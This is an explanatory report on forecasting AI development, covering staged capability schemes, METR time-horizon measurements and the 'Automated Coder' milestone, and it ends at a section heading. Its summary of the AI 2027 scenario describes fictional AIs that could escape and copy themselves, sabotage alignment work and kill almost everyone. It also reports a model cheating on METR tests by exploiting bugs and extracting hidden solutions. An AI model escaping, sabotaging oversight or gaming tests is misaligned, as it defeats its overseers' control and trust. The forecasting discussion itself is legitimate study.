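# Forecasting the path of AI development: stages, developers' promises and hurdles

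## What a forecast of AI's development path consists of

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow. Participants in the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, where AI research began, already answered a poll about future progress (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Most forecasters since then have tried to predict when machine intelligence will reach roughly human level. AI at that level is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ.

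A single date for AGI leaves out important details, such as the delay between the first AGI system and its wider effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers at the research organisation RAND, describes a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the scientist is predicting when the first AGI system will exist and the economist is predicting when AGI will affect the world.

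A trajectory forecast sets out ordered stages, a separate date or probability for each, and the conditions they depend on, including whatever could delay them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a small group of forecasters, describes such a path. In it, AI first takes over all the programming at a leading AI company, then all of the company's AI research, and later far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

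The dates on such a path depend on each other. Eli Lifland, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If AI automates programming within a year, then programming needed less computing power and ingenuity than many people supposed, and the later stages probably need less too. Kokotajlo is not sure of this. He suspects that if programming is automated late, the later stages could follow very quickly, because the world would have built up a lot of computing hardware by then.

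### Stages, trends, promises and hurdles

A stage is a point on the path defined clearly enough that an observer could say whether AI has reached it. One example from Sarma and colleagues is AI that completes several-week software projects on its own. "AI transforms society" is too vague as worded, because two people could look at the same society and disagree about whether it had happened.

To estimate when a stage will arrive, most forecasters look for a quantity that has been measured for years and extend its trend. The computation used to train the most advanced models, for instance, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such a quantity an indicator and the event to be forecast a target. Forecasters have to assume how the indicator relates to the target, and this assumption is often the weakest part of the forecast.

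Developers contribute promissory claims, which are public statements that their technology will do something by some time, made while they still need money, staff or permission to do it. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company had an internal goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian news report. A goal with that caveat is a weaker claim than a prediction, and a forecaster has to recognise this before using it.

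A hurdle is anything technical, economic, legal or political that could delay or block a stage. For example, if factories cannot make enough chips, training computation grows more slowly, which delays every stage that depends on it.

The AI Futures Project uses a fairly typical method. Its forecasters start with a measured trend in AI's programming ability, guess what level the stage requires, and extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach it. They then adjust the date for limits on chips, investment, recruitment or energy, which would slow progress, and for AI that speeds up AI research, which would accelerate it.

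Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating from trends works for tasks that AI already does with some competence but is misleading for tasks it cannot yet do at all. In early 2025, he wrote, there were no good tests of AI on robotics or remote office work, and a straight line through the near-zero scores on such tests might have put success decades or centuries away. He would instead reason from the difficulty of the task, judged by how much computation the human brain spends on it, how much training data exists, and how easily a system can find out whether it has succeeded. However, estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in biological assumptions can move a forecast by decades. The dispute matters less for programming than for robotics, because AI already does a lot of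 programming and there are trends to extend.

### Reading the numbers

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the dates on which a stage might arrive, which gives a probability distribution. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the stage has a 50% chance of having arrived. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that programming would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His median was five years after the 10% point but more than fifty years before the 90% point. These dates were later than the model's own output, mainly because Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He has since moved to earlier dates.

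In a distribution that lopsided, the most likely year usually comes before the median, which makes the title of *AI 2027* easy to misread. Lifland told AXRP that the team considered 2027 close to the most likely year for the events it described, while his own median for AGI was around 2031.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. It stops being informative once the best systems score near the maximum, and its scores are misleading if the questions were in a system's training data. Training compute is the total computation used to develop a model. Better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, so modellers often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for gains in efficiency.

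Time horizon measures an AI system's performance by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. Its testers time skilled people on tasks of different lengths, or estimate the time where they have no measurement, and then run an AI system on the same tasks. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the testers fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the system itself may finish much sooner.

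Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the trend continues, the wait for a stage equals the doubling time multiplied by log₂(*G*/*H*), where *H* is the present value and *G* is the value the stage requires. For example, if the horizon is now one hour and the stage requires 160 hours, about a month of work, the gap is about 7.3 doublings. The stage is then about 44 months away with a doubling time of six months, or about 29 months away with a doubling time of four months.

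A small error in the requirement changes the forecast little, since raising it to 320 hours adds only one doubling. But the uncertainty can be much larger. Kokotajlo has asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to fully automate programming, or whether a horizon of a hundred years would be needed. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or about five years at six months per doubling. Some forecasters also expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which they call superexponential growth, and that would shorten the wait.

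Uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up a kind of work. An uplift of 1 means no effect, and 2 means the work goes twice as fast. Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by less. If programming takes up half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still needs 55% of its former time, an overall uplift of about 1.8. AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which faster programming does not provide.

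A conditional forecast holds only under a stated assumption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided to assume in future forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They conceded that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had not been using the assumption in their documentation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's November update, has a similar condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

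To get the real-world chance of an event from a conditional forecast, a reader has to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose a stage has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows AI down. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, and a slowdown would certainly push the stage past that date, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. That 20% covers most legal and political hurdles, and the conditional forecast leaves it out.

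### Who makes the forecasts

Survey organisers ask AI researchers how likely a milestone is to be reached by a given year, or by what year it has a given chance of being reached. The respondents know the technology well, but people who chose to work on AI may be more hopeful about it than others. The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold gather predictions from many people and reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices. A participant with money in AI companies may care more about moving the published forecast than about being right, and Sarma and colleagues warn that rich participants can move it most easily in thinly traded markets on distant events. Platforms also need questions that someone can settle, so they tend to ask about something narrower and easier to achieve than AGI in the broad sense.

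Modelling groups such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project write equations for the growth of computing power, research effort and AI ability, and use them to project dates. Many of the input values are judgement calls. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unintentionally chosen some values to confirm their existing beliefs, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

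Scenario writers narrate one course of events in detail so that other people can say where they disagree. Lifland told AXRP that his team also wanted a wide readership and thought a story would make the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument would. Those aims give a writer some reason to favour a gripping sequence of events. Each added detail also makes the whole scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, a drawback his team knowingly accepted.

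Developers know about models that nobody outside has seen, and they have the most to gain if investors and officials believe their forecasts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes such a system as working alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies at once. The large technology companies' spending is also a kind of forecast, though a company may spend heavily because it fears a rival's success, even if it hasn't concluded that success is near.

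Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between independent methods as a reason for more confidence, but the methods may not be fully independent. When Kokotajlo estimated how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies, he relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. The AI Futures Project says the staff probably overestimate the effect. If the employees are wrong, some of their error carries over into the outside forecast.

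### The Automated Coder

The date at which AI can do all of a leading AI company's software engineering is a good test case for these methods. The AI Futures Project calls this stage the Automated Coder, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so no company has to lay anyone off for the stage to arrive, and human engineers may still be useful when it does. The stage also does not require AI to take over the rest of AI research, such as deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

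Every part of a forecast bears on when an Automated Coder will arrive. Time horizon and uplift are the measured trends. Altman's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 implies an Automated Coder by then, if he means a system that needs no human programmers. A shortage of chips or training data could delay the Automated Coder.

Forecasters want the date because of what might come next. AI that does AI research could produce AI that does it even better, and Lifland's group thinks this loop might run very fast. Programming is the best-measured part of the research, so the group dates its automation first and estimates the later stages from there. But the date doesn't determine how fast AI improves afterwards, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power. In the group's simulations, the rise after full automation of research sometimes takes months and sometimes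 stalls until more computing power becomes available.

A government has a more practical reason. A company could reach the stage internally before the public sees any product, so an official who waits for visible effects on the economy will learn of it late. Sarma and colleagues think officials can respond to job losses as they appear in the labour market, but need to track AI capabilities directly for safety and security. They propose deciding in advance which signs should make a government revise its plans, for example that AI has automated more than half of AI research. They also think a probability alone gives an official little to act on. A 20% chance that AI reaches a stage by some year becomes useful when the forecaster adds how much a change in investment, strategy or diplomacy would move it.

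## Choosing and defining the stages

A forecaster can divide the path of AI development by what AI systems can do, how much of AI research they take over, or how widely they are used. The choice affects both the predicted dates and who will be able to tell whether the forecast came true.

Four tests help to judge a stage. People outside the company that builds the AI should be able to observe the stage. It should have a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the stage has arrived. The forecaster should have a reason for placing it before the next stage. And someone should face a decision that depends on it. Most stages in use fail at least one of these tests.

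### Stages by capability

The best-known scheme of this kind, Levels of AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*), comes from Google DeepMind. It rates an AI system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. At Level 1 ("Emerging"), a system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2 ("Competent") requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 ("Expert") the 90th and Level 4 ("Exceptional") the 99th. At Level 5, the system outperforms everyone. Above Level 1, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

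A system can reach a level on one narrow task or across most non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at Level 5 for that task. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1 as general systems. They think Level 2 is probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. They match OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Level 4, so two forecasts of "AGI by 2030" could refer to systems two levels apart.

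Under this scheme, a system reaches a level once it has demonstrated the required ability, whether or not anyone deploys it. Laws and public attitudes can delay deployment, so requiring deployment would mix those hurdles with the technical ones. Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people may decide to give a very capable system little freedom.

The scheme's main weakness is its lack of a resolution criterion. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and did not fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Two people with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether a system has reached Level 2. It's easier to show that a system has not reached a level, since that only requires finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

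OpenAI has its own five levels, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. According to the news site PYMNTS, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. At the time, OpenAI believed it was at the first level and close to the second.

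The two reports differ on the fourth level. In the Axios list, an innovator "can aid in invention", while PYMNTS describes AI that can develop innovations. Plenty of ordinary software aids in invention, but far fewer systems could develop an innovation themselves, so a forecast for this level might move by years depending on which wording the forecaster used. According to Quartz, OpenAI's executives drew up the levels and can change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board, which makes the levels a poor basis for a forecast that someone else has to grade. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, also asked where AGI was on the scale, since building it is the company's stated purpose.

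The order of OpenAI's levels isn't obvious either. An AI system might contribute a decisive calculation to an invention without being able to work for several days on a user's errands.

### Stages by automation of AI research

*AI 2027* uses stages that follow the work of an AI company, and it dates them as follows in the version of its scenario where nobody slows down.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
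|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

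The team spaced the stages by estimating how long people working alone would take to get from each one to the next, then shortening that time to account for help from AI. For example, if people alone would need two years and AI made the research ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to about ten weeks.

The coding stage comes first because judgement about which experiments to run, which *AI 2027* calls research taste, is harder to train. Feedback comes slowly and there is less data. Once AI does all the coding, the company can quickly build training environments that teach this judgement.

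The story around these dates is the fullest example of a staged path. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025, when AI agents are unreliable as assistants but specialised ones already save programmers hours of work. Late that year, OpenBrain builds record-size data centres and trains Agent-1, a model intended mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, the company improves its algorithms 50% faster with AI than it would without it. In mid-2026, China's government begins to merge the country's AI research. At the end of the year, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-1, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

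In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of progress on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model secret, partly because the safety team finds that it might be able to escape and copy itself if it tried. Chinese spies steal it in February. In March, new training methods produce Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks.

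OpenBrain spends April trying to make Agent-3 honest, and its staff cannot be sure they have succeeded. In May the President and his advisers, who have seen an early version of Agent-3, agree that AGI is probably imminent. By June most of the company's staff have nothing useful to contribute, though removing the human researchers would still halve the pace of research. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. In August the White House draws up contingency plans, including one for attacking Chinese data centres.

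By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a single copy of which does AI research better than any human. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

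The story then splits into two endings, which Lifland summarised on AXRP. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. Robots build more robots in 2028, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI. Its systems turn out to be aligned, though nobody could be confident beforehand that they would be.

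Lifland said the team wanted to show what success might look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. The team also tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics realistic.

Some parts of the story deserve more trust than others. The team based 2025 and 2026 largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the forecast depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and the team thought AI might advance from nearly automating research engineering to superhuman ability at everything up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Many of the details are even less likely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems acquire.

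### Stages by reach into the world

Sarma and colleagues divide the path into stages by how far a capability has spread. "Capability existence" means that the first system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. "Operational deployment" means that widely used products or workflows include the capability. "Societal transformation onset" means that it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

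These stages have the clearest order of any in use, because a capability must exist before anyone can deploy it. The time between them is much less certain. In *AI 2027*, only four months pass between the superhuman coder and the public release of a weaker version. Economists who study how slowly earlier technologies spread expect much longer gaps. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might shorten the gap by helping with its own deployment.

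A government has to trade early warning against visibility. The existence of a capability gives the most warning but is the hardest to observe, and even a controlled test might not confirm it, because benchmarks cover narrow tasks. Deployment is visible in sales and usage. Transformation would eventually appear in official statistics, but "significant scale" needs a numerical threshold before anyone can judge whether a forecast about it was correct.

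Some people instead define a threshold by what goes into the AI, such as the amount of computation used in training. Regulators may find this easier to administer, but Sarma and colleagues call it crude because the same amount of computation can produce different capabilities. Companies might also aim to stay just below the threshold, and they often keep the figures secret.

*Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019) takes its stages from the history of computing and the web. In the first phase, standardization, companies agree on common formats so that their products work together. The open design of the IBM PC did this for computing in 1981, and the page format HTML did it for the web. In the second, usability, the technology becomes usable without training, as computers did with the Macintosh's graphical interface in 1984. In the third, consumerization,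 ordinary people can build and share things with it. In the fourth, which the paper calls foundationalization, the technology becomes infrastructure that people hardly notice, and businesses designed around it dominate.

The phases describe what to expect from industry and customers, which capability levels leave out. They might help a regulator decide when to set standards. However, the pattern comes from two closely related technologies and was easier to see in hindsight. In 2019 Miikkulainen and colleagues thought AI still had to go through standardization. Three years later ChatGPT, one company's product, reached 100 million users within two months of launch, without the interchangeable parts they had expected to come first. The order they proposed was therefore a weak guide to when the public would start using AI.

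### How wording moves the dates

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, a stage it called high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2047. The median answer for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116.

Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, think the later stage requires economic deployment as well as capability, which could explain some of the gap. But jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. At least part of the 69 years probably reflects how respondents reacted to the wording. It may be easier to imagine a machine doing one more task than the last human occupation disappearing. A different framing of the question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even if the definition stayed the same.

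The medians also moved a long way between surveys. A year earlier they had been 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation, so the first date came forward by 13 years and the second by 48. Both dates moved in the same direction, which is some evidence that the researchers had really changed their minds. But the size of the change depends so heavily on the question that it would be unwise to treat either date as precise.

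A label can also change its meaning from one document to another. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task. In another place they use an older definition from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI could meet the older definition well before the stricter one. The 2047 date uses the stricter definition, so a reader who applied it to the older one would expect AI that does most jobs to arrive later than the researchers did.

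Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### The objection from uneven abilities

AI systems are very good at some tasks and bad at others that people find easier. Agent-1 in *AI 2027* knows practically every programming language but struggles with a simple video game it hasn't played before. Real systems are similarly uneven. Sarma and colleagues summarise work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested models on ten areas of human cognition and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory.

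Any sequence of stages is hard to apply if abilities improve at different speeds, because AI may reach a stage only in part, or do some of the work of a later stage before finishing an earlier one. A dangerous ability might also appear well before AGI, however AGI is defined. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that learns chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning.

One reply is to require a minimum standard in every area. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its Levels, divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculating the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. A system that scored above the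 median in nine faculties and below it in the tenth would have a significant weakness, however good its average. The strongest profile the paper describes is the 99th percentile in all ten, and even then it recommends further checks before drawing conclusions.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) turns this idea into a formal rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, a system must achieve the score that level requires in every family, and its results must also meet conditions on how well they hold up when the tests change slightly. If a level requires 50 in each of three families, a system that scores 95, 90 and 20 does not reach it, even though its average is 68.

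With a rule like this, uneven progress can't put the levels out of order. If each level requires at least as much as the one before in every family, any system that reaches a higher level has also met the requirements of the lower ones. The stage stays well defined even if it takes a long time to reach.

The reply succeeds as a matter of definition, but it makes the date depend on whichever ability AI acquires last. AI could put many programmers out of work, or help someone build a weapon, years before it passed the test in all ten faculties, so a government that waited for that stage before responding would be late. The date also depends on the list of faculties, because adding an eleventh could delay the stage but never bring it forward. Nobody can fully apply the test yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition,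 which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

The comparison group also matters. Above the lowest level, the original scheme compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas the newer proposal uses a broad sample of educated adults. Beating the median adult at a legal problem is much easier than beating the median lawyer, so the same percentile can describe systems with quite different abilities.

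Other researchers count partial success as a stage. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the Levels for treating generality as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. A forecaster could then predict when AI will handle a moderately wide range of work without having to predict when it will handle the full range.

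### How the Automated Coder does on the tests

The AI Futures Project later replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a stage that allows for uneven abilities. A superhuman coder must be able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, so a single weakness is enough to delay that stage. An AI qualifies as an Automated Coder if the company would rather lose its engineers than the AI, even if the engineers are still better at a few things. OpenBrain keeps its engineers after March 2027 because they are useful for managing teams of AI coders, which would not stop its AI from qualifying under the newer definition.

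Outsiders would have trouble telling when the stage arrives. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house for months, and Britain's AI institute learns nothing about it because the company promised access before "deployment" and defined that word to mean external release. The systems that rival companies release in July only approach what OpenBrain had in January. Outsiders could watch a real company's hiring, but this would be weak evidence, because a company might keep engineers it doesn't need or dismiss some just to save money.

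The resolution criterion is precisely worded but difficult to apply. Because the choice is hypothetical, someone must judge what the company would prefer. Executives could reasonably disagree, and they would have reasons to slant their answers. A company raising money might claim too early that it had reached the stage, while one worried about regulation might deny having reached it. The answer could also depend on how long the company would have to adjust, and on whether researchers who write code count as software engineers.

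The stage's place in the order is easier to justify. AI can learn coding from tasks with checkable answers, whereas good judgement about research is harder to measure and train, so coding could plausibly come first. The boundary may still be blurred. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 already has the research taste of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile two months before coding is fully automated.

It also matters to real decisions. An official might want to tighten security around a company's models before they reach the stage, because anyone who stole them after that would gain a tool for speeding up AI research. In the story, extra security requirements come too late to stop the theft of Agent-2.

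The company's own staff are best placed to verify the Automated Coder because they can see how much work each engineer and each AI system does. Outside auditors could check their account if they had the same access. They might spend several weeks comparing a team that works without AI with one that works without human engineers, although this would be expensive and a short trial might miss problems that build up in the code. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results in their tests, and the same requirement would make sense here. Without that access, a forecaster could use a substitute that outsiders can test on released models, such as the several-week software projects that Sarma and colleagues suggest. The substitute would probably give a later date than the stage itself, because outsiders could only start testing after the release.

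## Putting dates on the stages

Outsiders cannot watch a company decide whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI, so forecasters date the Automated Coder from things they can measure. The simplest method extends a trend, such as the one in METR's time horizons. With *d* as the doubling time, the wait is, as before,

*t* = *d* × log₂(target ÷ current).

The forecaster has to supply a current value, a doubling time and a target. METR measures the current value, though with wide error bars. The doubling time depends on which years and tasks go into the trend, and the target is mostly a guess.

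### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It combined two existing sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new short ones. The tasks take humans between one second and 16 hours each. Nearly all of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

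According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR pays them to finish as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It runs each AI model six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The falling curve that the testers fit to the results relates success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. It can be written as

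*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls off. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.58, which is a gentle slope. A model can manage half of the five-hour tasks and still fail a fifth of the half-hour ones.

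A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original trend, from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. Much of this drop came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

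METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find a model's horizon, testers need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't, and few tasks are left that the best models can't do. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The human times for long tasks are also less reliable, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the others.

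The uncertainty was already large below that limit. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions so often that its estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted those runs. METR considered none of these values reliable.

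### From three hours to a working year

The highest 80% horizon on METR's chart in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. If AI becomes an Automated Coder when its 80% horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of about 645 (2,000 ÷ 3.1), which takes 9.3 doublings. A target of three working years adds 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3).

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Date for one working year | Date for three working years |
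|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's 50% horizons since 2024 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in early 2026 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | October 2031 | September 2032 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by more than three years, while tripling the target moves it by five months to a year. The 89-day doubling time needs the most caution because METR fitted it to only about two years of 50% horizons and published it before correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so applying the rate to 80% horizons is reasonable, but the August 2028 date depends on doing so.

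Errors in the starting value also matter. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. A forecast that names a single month for the Automated Coder is far more precise than the measurements allow.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's two-hour tasks are best understood as tasks that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite end, whereas real projects depend on earlier conversations and changing goals. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it.

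The trend seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Earlier that year, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had objected that many readers took a trend in software tasks as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years.

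For the Automated Coder, figures from inside AI companies are more relevant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

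In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. METR horizons estimated from general benchmark scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

If the formula starts from 16 minutes in October 2026, reaching a working year takes 12.9 doublings. The forecast that assumes a doubling every four months then moves from June 2029 to early 2031. This probably overstates the delay. Forecasters who chose a whole year as the target did so partly to allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work, so starting from the 16-minute real-work figure counts that gap twice.

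Naam's claim about speed would weaken the forecasts more, if it holds. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. However, OpenAI's figures at lower success rates look much better. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. Both would have to improve before a company could do without its engineers.

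### Curves that level off and curves that speed up

Exponential growth has to stop eventually, and many technologies have followed an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The usual S-curve is the logistic. If *E* is the value an exponential trend would give and *L* is the ceiling, the logistic gives *E* ÷ (1 + *E*/*L*). While *E* is small compared with *L*, the logistic and exponential curves are almost identical.

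If the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is the exponential value, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 120 hours would put the model at 10.9 hours. A test with an interval of 5 to 66 hours could not detect that difference. Early data are compatible with a ceiling of either 120 or 20,000 hours. The horizon would never reach 2,000 hours under the lower ceiling, but under the higher one it would get there less than three weeks later than on the exponential curve, assuming four months per doubling.

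METR does not fit an S-curve to its trend, because it has seen no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is sensible, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely. A forecaster who expects progress to level off needs to base the ceiling on something other than the trend, such as a limit on chips or training data.

Growth could also speed up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in 25 months, in June 2028 instead of June 2029, and becomes infinite in September 2029. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI no longer does worse as tasks get longer, as is roughly true of people who can keep working on a project for years. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve did, but that comparison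 ended before AI was doing much AI research.

### Models built on computing power

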